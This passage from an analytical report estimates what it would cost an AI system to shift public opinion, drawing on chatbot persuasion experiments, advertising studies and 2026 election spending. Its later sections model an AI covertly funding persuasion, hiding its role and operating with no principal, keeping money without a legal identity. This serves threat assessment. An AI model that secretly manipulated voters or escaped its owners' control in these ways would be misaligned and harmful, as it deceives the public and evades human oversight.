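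The table shows how this could affect the $20,000 campaign. In the case with rivals, ten times as many videos compete for the same attention, so each video loses nine-tenths of its views. In the case with filters, the AI has made 100 variants of each of 100 ideas, and the platform lets only one variant of each idea through.

| Case | Expected hits | Expected views | Price per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
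| Made by people, $300,000 | 10 | 37 million | $8.11 |
| Made by AI, $20,000 | 10 | 37 million | $0.54 |
| Made by AI, with rivals | 1 | 3.7 million | $5.41 |
| Made by AI, with filters | 0.1 | 370,000 | $54 |
| Made by AI, with both | 0.01 | 37,000 | $541 |

With competition from rivals alone, the AI's videos are still cheaper than advertising, but strict filters make them far more expensive. The filter case is deliberately harsh, since some filters only stop one user from seeing several similar posts, and different users could still see different variants. The 100 videos that got through might also be the best of each batch. The true price could be almost anywhere between 54 cents and $54, depending mainly on how many different ideas the AI has.

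### When more attempts stop helping

Money pays for more attempts at a hit video, and AI lowers the price of each attempt. Money still limits a campaign with $20,000 and plenty of ideas, because another $20,000 would buy another 10,000 videos, of which about ten would be hits.

At larger budgets, making more videos probably adds few views. Ten views for every American adult, the target in "What advertising reach costs", would take 2.6 billion views, or about 700,000 videos at 3,700 views each. Paying people to make them would cost $21 million, close to the $26 million that advertising costs at $10 per 1,000 impressions. Making them with AI would cost $1.4 million. But 700,000 videos for one cause would compete with each other for the same viewers, and the AI would need enough ideas to keep them from looking alike. With $10 million it could make five million videos, and doubling that number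 would probably add few views. It would get more from boosting its best posts or hiring creators whom people already trust, both of which cost money. It would still have to turn the views into changed minds (see "Turning reach into changed minds").

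## Turning reach into changed minds

Estimates of how many people a political message persuades differ widely. In one survey experiment, a three-minute video persuaded about one in six viewers. In the last two months before American general elections, campaigns have persuaded about one in 800 of the voters they contacted, an effect hard to distinguish from zero. The estimated cost per persuaded person depends mainly on which figure an analyst uses.

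### Two experiments with chatbots

Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people before comparing the costs of chatbots and advertising. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

In the first experiment, in December 2024, one group watched a video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, which argued for the same policy. It told one group that it was an AI and the other that it was a human teacher. A placebo group watched an unrelated video. A typical participant in the chats typed about 100 words in four messages, and the chatbot wrote about 260.

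The chatbot and the video of the teacher were about equally persuasive. Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was 15.5 percentage points higher among people who had used the chatbot than in the placebo group, and 15.7 points higher among those who had watched the video. Five weeks later, the differences were 6.9 and 7.0 points, though about a third of participants didn't return for the second survey. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human.

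A three-minute video is much longer than most political advertising, so the second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and covered three issues. The table shows the increase in support, in percentage points, compared with a placebo group.

| Position | Chatbot | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
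| No increase in the minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, chatbots and ads persuaded the same share of people. Chen and colleagues didn't survey these participants again, so nobody knows how much of the short ads' effect lasted.

Chatbots have since become more persuasive than standard campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found this by testing seven newer models on 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok, made by xAI, the least.

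### Where the $100 comes from

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $100 with advertising and $48 to $74 with a chatbot. They started from the five-week effect, which they rounded to 5 points, close to the average across the three tuition questions in their survey.

People pay more attention in a survey than they do to an ad on YouTube. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a 16-point survey effect would remain if the video ran as an ad that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, the lowest was 1% and the highest was 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the campaign price of $50 per 1,000 impressions, the sum is:

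effect per impression = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

cost per persuaded voter = $50 / (1,000 × 0.0005) = $100

The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. They ran one set of ads on Meta's platforms that only invited people to chat and another that offered them $1, and they also paid people on Prolific. The price for each method includes about 5 cents for running the model.

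| How people were found | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. This assumes that a chatbot works as well in the field as in the survey, whereas the ad keeps 1% of its survey effect.

With a 5-point effect and a $50 CPM, an ad's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. The next table gives this cost for each of the experts' figures, both at a $50 CPM and at $8.10, the top of Google's own price range for the same kind of ad.

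| Share of survey effect that survives | At a $50 CPM | At an $8.10 CPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $16.20 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7.14 | $1.16 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $0.27 |

At $50, advertising becomes cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect. At $8.10, advertising is cheaper even using the lowest expert's figure. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

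Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. Their choice makes chatbots look cheap, which makes sense for researchers who want to avoid understating the danger of chatbots, but it is a poor guide to what an AI with a budget would buy.

A chatbot's measured effect should probably be reduced less than an ad's, because somebody who has typed four replies has certainly noticed the message, whereas an unskippable ad can play with nobody watching. But keeping 100% of the effect would be too generous. The transcripts suggested that people on Prolific were easier to persuade, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta. In the campaign that offered $1, 59% of users typed nothing. The $53 estimate counts everyone who typed at least one message, and counting only those who typed two or more raises it to about $73.

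Three smaller problems affect the ad estimate. The experts predicted the effect one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the experts' discount to an effect that had already faded for five weeks. That effect also came from the three-minute video, far longer than the ads whose prices they used. And the estimate counts people as "votes" if they came to support a tuition policy, which is different from voting for another candidate.

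### What campaigns achieve in real elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the best evidence on candidates. Kalla is also one of Chen's co-authors. The paper combines 40 earlier field studies with nine new ones, in which a canvassing organisation spoke to voters at their doors. In most of these studies, a real campaign contacted a random selection of voters, and researchers compared them with voters it had not contacted.

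| Contest and timing | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 |
| Primary election | 4.5 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 |

Only the ballot measure average is clearly above zero. The range for general elections close to election day is narrow, though, and its upper end is about one voter in 175. The middle case in "What accounts and paid staff cost" puts canvassing wages at $6.25 per conversation. At that wage cost, a vote costs $5,000 if it takes 800 conversations to win and about $1,100 if it takes 175. At the ballot measure rate, a vote costs about $190.

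Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. By the last weeks of a general election, most voters have heard the arguments they care about and have settled on their usual party. In primaries and ballot measures, they have no party label to follow. Kalla and Broockman doubt that voters in general elections have heard too much for one more contact to matter, because hard-fought primaries and ballot measures also involve heavy campaigning, and most voters in their canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit.

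They found two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes won votes when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had spent heavily to identify voters who would care. In another case, a canvassing group learned from early experiments which voters were responding and moved its staff towards them. Both methods require money and time.

Kalla and Broockman had few studies of online advertising to draw on, but two large experiments from the 2020 presidential election have since supplied much of the missing evidence. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the vote and found no detectable change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates. Chmel and colleagues put the difference in exposure at about 140 ads per person, most of them from the party the person already supported. The result is therefore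 weak evidence about ads aimed at the other party's supporters.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a programme aimed at persuadable people. A progressive group spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump, in an experiment covering 2 million voters in five closely contested states. On average, turnout didn't change. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though both estimates are imprecise. The programme cost about $4.50 per voter in the experiment, so each additional Biden-leaning voter cost more than $1,000. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people changed sides.

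Even many hours of political media have modest effects. Chmel and colleagues cite an experiment by Broockman and Kalla (2025) in which people watched CNN instead of Fox News for almost six hours a week over four weeks. The switch changed their views slightly less than following five progressive creators did (about 0.1 standard deviations).

### Which discount to use

The gap between surveys and elections has at least two causes. One is that people give ads less attention outside a survey, which is why Chen's estimate includes a discount. Another is that people are less willing to change their party than their opinion about tuition fees. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in surveys. Even though these people had to watch, the ads had only small effects on their opinions of the candidates and on how they planned to vote.

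The campaign ads in Chen's second experiment raised support for a policy by an average of about 13 points. Contact in a ballot measure campaign has about a quarter of that effect, and late contact in a general election has about 1% of it. These shares are only a rough guide, because a piece of mail or a visit isn't the same as one showing of an ad. The 1% discount seems to suit an AI trying to elect a presidential candidate, while the experts' median of 14% seems more realistic for an AI trying to change opinion on an issue that the parties haven't fought over.

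An advertiser can also test its ads before paying to show them widely. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 such tests, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 survey respondents. Some ads were noticeably more persuasive than others, but common theories about what makes an ad work were poor predictors of which ads would do better. If testing finds an ad that is 50% better than average, that is worth another $5 million of advertising to a campaign with $10 million, but only $5,000 to a campaign with $10,000, and $5,000 may not cover the cost of the test. An AI could write hundreds of versions for almost nothing, but it would still need people to test them on.

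### More persuasive chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 paid British participants recruited through Prolific. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the gain from ten times as much computing power at about 1.6 points. An AI campaign might therefore do well with a cheap model trained to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

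*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes attempts to change people's views of real candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people chatted with an AI for about six minutes. An AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Lin and colleagues consider the effects they found larger than those of typical video ads.

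The 3.9 points are an average movement on a 100-point scale, not the percentage of Trump voters who switched. Nearly everyone moving a little could produce the same average without changing any votes, so an analyst can't use it in the formula for the cost per persuaded person. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). At least some participants were probably paid, since Prolific lists the study in its catalogue of research citations.

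In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe the four experiments that Clark summarised. They paid participants about £12 an hour. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the change in rating compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

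| Persuader | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was measurably better than the AI.

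The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

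The AI therefore needs an audience willing to read a lot. Six replies of 294 words each come to almost 1,800 words. People will read that much when they are paid to, but few would do so for an ad, and a 30-second video has room for only about 75 words. So an AI that buys ordinary advertising has to give up much of what makes it persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Participants had only just received this money, so larger gifts from their own savings might be harder to win.

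### How long the change lasts

Most people who change their minds later change back. The table compares the effect at the end of an experiment with the effect measured later. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for the share of people supporting a policy, and those from Hackenburg and colleagues are for average agreement on a 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Later effect | Time between |
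|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | 15.5 | 6.9 | 5 weeks |
| Three-minute video (Chen and colleagues) | 15.7 | 7.0 | 5 weeks |
| AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5 to 10 months |

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect of the AI dialogues lasted more than a month. The effect of television ads may fade faster. In one of the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected, ads raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points at first, but a later survey found no effect. The effect of appeals for donations also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeals made a detectable difference to donations.

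The fading seems to slow over time. If the effect kept fading at the rate in Chen's experiment, where 55% was lost in five weeks, only about 0.1% would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, issues and countries, but it suggests that a small group of people change their minds permanently.

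Analysts therefore need to choose when to count persuaded people. Suppose a $3 conversation persuades 15% of people at first, but 7% are still persuaded after five weeks and 2% after ten months. The cost per persuaded person rises from $20 to $43 and then to $150.

A campaign with a deadline can save money by persuading people just before it. In a general election, however, ads cost most in the final weeks, when voters are also hardest to move. A campaign without a deadline has to keep paying. If it costs $20 to change someone's mind and half of those people change back every month, winning 10,000 people costs $200,000 and keeping the number at 10,000 costs another $100,000 a month, for a total of $1.3 million over a year. This assumes that a second conversation works as well as the first, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the questions still to be tested. Repeated conversations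 could also build on each other and make the change last longer.

### Getting people into the conversation

All of these chatbot results come from people who had agreed to talk. Chen and colleagues found that very few people do. Their Meta ads offering $1 reached 8,253 users, and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the ad to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. At the prices they paid, this would cost about $4.2 million. They suspect a real campaign would do worse, because people respond better to invitations from a university.

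Combining the two steps gives the share of the whole audience that the campaign persuades:

0.9% who chat × 5% of those persuaded = about 0.045%

An ordinary ad persuades 0.05% of the people who see it, even on the pessimistic assumption that only 1% of the effect measured in surveys survives. The two methods therefore persuade about the same number of people in the same audience. If 14% of the ad's effect survives, showing it once to 130 million people would persuade 910,000.

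A better persuader improves only the second step. If the chatbot's effect doubled from 5 to 10 points, the same 1.1 million conversations would persuade about 115,000 people instead of 57,000, at half the cost per person. Even a chatbot that convinced everyone it talked to would persuade less than 1% of the people who saw the ad. Those who chat may also be the wrong people, since firm opponents of a policy have little reason to accept an invitation to discuss it.

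Prolific supplies willing participants, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign could talk to all of them for about $263,000 and persuade 5,500. After that, more money would only pay for repeat conversations with the same people.

Other requests are expensive too. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports on two social media ad campaigns that asked people to follow Those Nerdy Girls, a reliable source of health information. The campaigns cost $492 in total and won three followers, or $164 each. Following an account takes one click, which is much less effort than a 14-minute conversation.

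Paying people can raise the number who agree to a conversation. Of the people who saw Chen's Meta ads, 0.4% typed at least one message when the ads offered no payment, and 1.2% did when they offered $1. The two sets of ads ran a month apart and looked different, so the payment may not explain the whole increase. Larger payments would presumably attract more people, but if one conversation in 20 changes a view, each extra dollar paid per conversation adds $20 to the cost of persuading one person.

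A campaign can pay people more to talk with an AI if the AI is more persuasive. A campaign willing to spend $100 per persuaded person could pay up to $5 for a conversation that works one time in 20, and $10 for one that works one time in ten. Nearly all of the cost is paying the listener. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80, while running the model in Chen's experiment cost about 5 cents.

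An AI inside a popular chatbot wouldn't have to pay for conversations. The most popular chatbots had about 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to an estimate that Chen and colleagues cite. Any other AI would have to start conversations by texting people, replying to them on social media or paying to invite them. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to continue the conversation when a voter replies. None of these studies measured the cost of persuading people that way.

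## Whether larger budgets persuade more people

Each additional person usually costs more to persuade than the last, so an AI that can persuade one person for $100 may not be able to persuade a million people for $100 million. If the cost per additional person rises steeply, money stops being the limit, because spending more persuades few additional people. Studies of American television advertising suggest that this cost rises slowly as long as opponents don't respond. Large budgets achieve much less when opponents also have plenty of money.

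### Why the next person costs more

Extra advertising tends to reach people who have already seen the ad many times. The people most open to the message change their minds early, so later ads mainly reach people they won't persuade. Buying more ad slots also means outbidding more rivals, and opponents may respond with their own ads.

A simple response curve shows what happens as the persuadable people run out. Suppose a message could persuade 100,000 people at most, and each $100,000 of advertising wins over about 1% of those who remain. Then:

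people persuaded = 100,000 × (1 − e^(−budget / $10 million))

| Budget | People persuaded | Cost of the next person | Gain from doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9,500 | $111 | 90% |
| $5 million | 39,300 | $165 | 61% |
| $10 million | 63,200 | $272 | 37% |
| $20 million | 86,500 | $739 | 14% |
| $40 million | 98,200 | $5,460 | 2% |

Money clearly limits how many people the campaign persuades at a budget of $1 million, but not at $40 million. At about $7 million, the campaign has won over half of the people it could ever persuade, and doubling the budget would increase the number persuaded by 50%. If the message could persuade a million people and the first ones still cost $100 each, the campaign would reach that halfway point at about $70 million. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how many people are persuadable as well as the cost of persuading the first few.

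The curve flattens sooner if ad prices rise with spending. If going from $10 million to $20 million raised the campaign's ad prices by half, the larger budget would persuade about 73,600 people instead of 86,500, only 16% more than the smaller budget.

Very small budgets may do worse than the curve suggests. The Institute for Free Speech (2009), which opposes limits on campaign money, studied more than 5,000 challengers in general elections for the House of Representatives between 1972 and 2006. About half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won. A campaign may have to reach a minimum size before voters notice it. But donors also avoid hopeless candidates, so some of these campaigns probably had little money because they were going to lose.

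In a contest, the result depends on the difference between the two sides' advertising. Suppose one side spends $10 million and the other $8 million. If the first side doubles its budget and the second doesn't change its own, the gap grows from $2 million to $12 million. If the second side also adds $10 million, the gap stays at $2 million and the extra spending has almost no effect.

Opposing campaigns air similar numbers of ads. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In Senate races, the average county got 1,758 Democratic ads and 1,637 Republican ads in the last two months before the election.

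### The 2026 midterms

Republicans spent $5.51 billion on advertising, compared with $5.11 billion for Democrats, but lost both chambers of Congress. Digiday reports that Republican spending was 27% higher than in the 2024 cycle, while Democratic spending was 4% lower.

Several of the largest spenders did badly. The amounts below come from *US midterms*, a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times republished, and most of the results come from El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026).

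| Spender | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group | over $558 million | Lost its top five races |
| Elon Musk, all races | over $445 million | 44 candidates had lost and at least 19 had won by the next morning |
| Elon Musk, Texas | $205 million | Ken Paxton lost the Senate race by 55.1% to 43% |
| Crypto industry | $166 million | Sherrod Brown, the target of $64 million of it, won in Ohio |

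The rows overlap because Musk gave $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund. Estimates of his total also vary with the donations and dates they include, and El Cronista's is $474 million. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026) cites a CNBC analysis of America PAC, which Musk founded. The PAC had spent nearly $87 million on 44 federal races, 93% of it on races Republicans lost.

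### Why the losers had so much money

These results don't show how the same candidates would have done with less money. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and in 2026 voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

Ohio shows how much the national mood can matter. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* reports that a crypto-funded group spent over $40 million there in 2024 to support Bernie Moreno, who beat Brown. Two years later the industry spent about 60% more against Brown, and he won. He faced a different Republican, but the change in mood probably explains the result better than advertising suddenly becoming less effective.

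Donors also send money where they fear losing. The Senate Leadership Fund used $158 million that Musk gave in September to support Paxton, in a state where Republicans normally win. Heavy spending can therefore accompany poor results even when the money helps, just as hospital patients who receive the most medicine often die at higher rates because they were sicker to begin with.

Donors can also spend heavily on candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political group, spent over $11.9 million on Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska and claimed some of the credit when he won easily. CBS News' *Conservative donors injected record cash into the midterms. It didn't pay off* (2026) mentions a study of House races since 2000 that linked higher spending to a better chance of winning. Neither that link nor Paxton's defeat can establish whether spending wins votes.

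The winners also had money to spend. The Straits Times notes that James Talarico in Texas, Jon Ossoff in Georgia and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan all outspent their Republican opponents' own campaigns. Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more than candidates for television ads. Republicans led in total spending by so little that Democrats would have bought as much advertising if they had paid about 7% less for it on average.

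In some states, both sides also had more advertising than most voters could have needed. TheWrap reports that Paxton and his allies spent more than $160 million on broadcast ads, about three times as much as Talarico's side. At $50 per 1,000 impressions, those budgets would buy about 135 impressions per Texas adult for Paxton and 45 for Talarico. Travis Trawick, who runs a political technology firm, told Digiday that campaigns were paying peak rates in the last three weeks to reach people who had already voted.

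Talarico's campaign manager, Seth Krasne, said that press coverage, social media and public appearances moved the campaign's private polls by double digits before any paid advertising began. He said the campaign then spent about $100 million on paid media. Free attention may have made that money more effective, but we can't know from this race how Talarico would have done without the attention.

### The same candidates, twice

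*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) compares House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, to separate the effect of money from the quality of the candidates. Suppose a challenger spends $500,000 and gets 40% of the vote, then spends $1 million in a rematch and gets 41%. The extra money seems to have added one point. Comparing her first result with that of a different challenger, who spent $1 million and got 48%, would suggest that the money added eight points, even though the second challenger might have been a better candidate.

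Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had reported. He concluded that spending by any candidate makes very little difference to the result. His method controls for anything that stays the same between the two elections it compares, such as a candidate's charm, but not for changes such as a scandal or a shift in the economy.

*Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, however, finds that spending by sitting senators helps them win elections, and that many more of them might lose if their challengers had equal budgets. It uses instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in spending unrelated to a candidate's popularity.

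Donors might keep giving even if spending had little effect. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, argue that most contributions come from individuals, who give as a way of taking part in politics. Contributions haven't risen much as a share of the American economy in over a century. If this argument is right, the size of political budgets is weak evidence that they persuade anyone. Ansolabehere and colleagues also found little link between contributions and how legislators vote, but that finding is about influencing politicians rather than the public.

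### Neighbouring counties with different ads

American television advertising comes closer to an experiment. Campaigns buy local ads for a whole television market at once, so neighbouring counties in different markets can have similar voters but see very different advertising. Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois, for example, have similar incomes and about 22,000 people each. Before the 2008 election, stations in Fayette's market, which centres on St Louis, aired thousands of presidential ads, while those in Shelby's market aired fewer than 20.

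In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such counties across the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares moved by about half a percentage point. They estimated the cost at about $170 per persuaded voter. Sides and colleagues used a similar method on elections up to 2018 and estimated $365 per vote in presidential races.

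Both groups of researchers looked for diminishing returns and found little sign of them. Spenkuch and Toniatti's results are consistent with roughly constant returns. The average county in their data had 71 presidential ads per adult, and some had more than 450. Sides and colleagues saw returns fall only at very high levels of advertising, where extra ads usually still won some votes. These campaigns were apparently on the early, nearly straight part of the response curve, where money limits how many votes they can win, even though each vote is expensive. Spenkuch and Toniatti point out that the curve must eventually flatten because the number of voters is finite.

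Paxton's advertising could have worked as well as advertising usually does, even though he lost by 12 points. If his side's ads gave him a lead of about 90 impressions per adult, Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate implies that they improved his margin by about two points. Sides and colleagues found that ads had roughly twice as much effect in Senate races as in presidential ones, which would make the gain about four points. The true gain may have been smaller, because this calculation assumes that each extra impression has the same effect even when the lead is unusually large.

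It is less clear that presidential ads change anyone's mind. Spenkuch and Toniatti also compared registered party members living near the edge of a television market. When Democrats had an advantage of about 20 ads per person, their turnout rose by almost two points relative to Republicans'. They calculate that changes in who votes could explain most or all of the ads' effect on the result. If so, the $170 paid for getting supporters to the polls and keeping opponents at home, and the number of people persuaded could have been close to zero.

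Sides and colleagues disagree, because they found no relationship between advertising and the two parties' relative turnout in neighbouring counties. They also point out that an ad that brought more Democrats to the polls should help every Democrat on the ballot, whereas ads mostly helped only the candidate they were about. This is good evidence that ads persuade voters in races for lesser offices, but the evidence for presidential races is mixed. An AI that wanted to change opinions should treat $170 as a low estimate.

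### Advertising for 288 brands

Companies seem to get less from extra advertising than political campaigns do. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television ads affected sales of 288 packaged consumer goods, such as soft drinks. For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised sales by 0.014%, so doubling its advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

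People would have bought most of these products without any advertising, so that 1% isn't the result of the doubling test. The profit figures are more useful. Only a third of brands made money on their advertising as a whole, and more than 80% of all brands lost money on an average week's ads. Some brands therefore profited from advertising but would have done better with less of it, as one would expect if returns diminish. Shapiro and colleagues' main formula assumes that each extra ad does less than the one before, but their overall results held up when they relaxed that assumption.

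They suggest that managers overspend partly because proof that ads are unprofitable could damage their careers. Earlier published studies may also have misled managers, since the average effects in reviews of that research were more than ten times the median they found. Political advisers have similar incentives. Jeff Cosgrove of TargetSmart, a political data firm, told TheWrap he had joked with a colleague that nobody gets fired for buying more television.

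### Where money does more

The same amount of money persuades more people when they know little about the subject. The table shows Sides and colleagues' estimates from neighbouring counties, with the cost per vote where they give one.

| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 extra ads, in points | Average number of ads from both sides | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 2,778 | $365 |
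| Senator | 0.038 | 2,986 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 3,266 | $125 |
| House member | 0.084 | 691 | – |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | 535 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 162 | – |

An ad in a race for state treasurer wins almost 20 times as many votes as an ad in a presidential race. If the two ads cost the same and reached the same number of people, a vote for treasurer would cost about $19. Voters know much less about candidates for lesser offices, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new. In surveys, 47% of people couldn't say how liberal or conservative House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates.

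The effect for treasurers comes from races with very little advertising, and nobody knows whether it would stay that high if a campaign bought 3,000 ads instead of 162. If an AI promoted an obscure cause, the price per person persuaded could start low and then rise quickly.

Kalla and Broockman's field studies suggest that spending can also persuade more voters in primaries and ballot measures than in general elections. In 2024, crypto-funded groups spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she lost. But one of her rivals also had far more money than she did, so the groups' spending may explain only part of her loss.

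The most one-sided contest of 2026 was California's Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. Opponents raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters 250 to 1, and the measure appeared to be failing on election night. Voters who are unsure about a proposal often vote no, so the opponents would probably have won some of their votes without spending that money.

A well-funded group without a strong opponent can still fail if it arrives late or backs the wrong candidate. The AI industry spent millions in the final stretch of South Carolina's Senate race, and its candidate lost. An AI-funded group also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governor's race in Florida, but he also had $15 million from the investor Ken Griffin.

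### When the money becomes the story

Visible spending can help the other side by giving it something to campaign against. Talarico, who relied on small donations from across the country, called his victory a message to billionaire donors. If every dollar a billionaire gives one candidate leads angry supporters of the opponent to give an extra 50 cents, the billionaire has to spend twice as much to gain the same funding lead.

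The clearest example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2025. Musk's groups spent more than $20 million supporting Brad Schimel, and Musk handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally. Schimel lost heavily after Democrats made Musk the focus of their campaign, according to ABC News' *Musk still plans a major role in midterm elections*.

The timing makes it hard to blame the result on Musk's money. According to a memo from one of his groups, Schimel began more than ten points behind and gained ground after a wave of negative ads. Schimel's support then fell in the last few days, and Musk responded with a burst of public appearances. Those appearances can't have caused a fall that had already begun, though Musk's involvement might have, since voters had known about it for weeks.

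Most claims of backlash come from winners, who like to say they beat big money, or from losers, who want to blame someone else for the result. None of these accounts measures how many votes changed because people disliked the donor. Backlash probably makes money from a famous and unpopular person less effective, but the 2026 results can't show by how much.

### An AI that chooses its subject

An AI could choose a subject on which most people have no firm opinion and nobody else is advertising, rather than compete for the most heavily contested votes in the country. Its spending would then affect opinion more as it does in the race for treasurer than in the race for president. The advantage might not last, because people with weakly held opinions can easily change them again, and success could attract an organised opponent.

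An AI might also hide its role, which would leave opponents with no unpopular donor to attack. But if journalists discovered that it had secretly paid for the campaign, the backlash could be much worse than the one Musk faced. The chance of discovery depends partly on who has to reveal their identity to buy advertising (see "Checks outside the payment system").

An AI could avoid the high prices before elections by advertising earlier, but people forget. Spenkuch and Toniatti describe an experiment by Gerber and colleagues, who randomly varied when campaign ads aired in 18 Texas television markets eleven months before the 2006 election for governor. The ads had a large effect on opinion at first, but almost all of it disappeared within two weeks. Sides and colleagues also found that ads aired in the summer had no effect on the result in November.

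Suppose an AI spends $1 million a month, persuades people for $100 each, and loses half of them every month. It persuades 10,000 people in the first month, and the total levels off at about 20,000. After five years it has spent $60 million, or about $3,000 for each person who still agrees with it. Doubling the monthly budget would raise the total to about 40,000, so money would still limit the total. Spending at the original rate for another five years would add almost nobody, except the few people who change their minds permanently.

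## How much money an AI could earn or be given

AI agents have earned little in tests with real money, often less than they cost to run. The largest sums an AI could spend already belong to organisations, so for now its budget for persuasion depends more on who funds it than on how good it is at business.

### Who is behind the AI

An AI with no principal acts on nobody's behalf, perhaps because its owner has abandoned it or lost control of it. It would have to earn money or attract gifts, pay for its own computing, and keep its money somewhere that doesn't require a legal identity (see "What identity checks on payments require, and where they stop").

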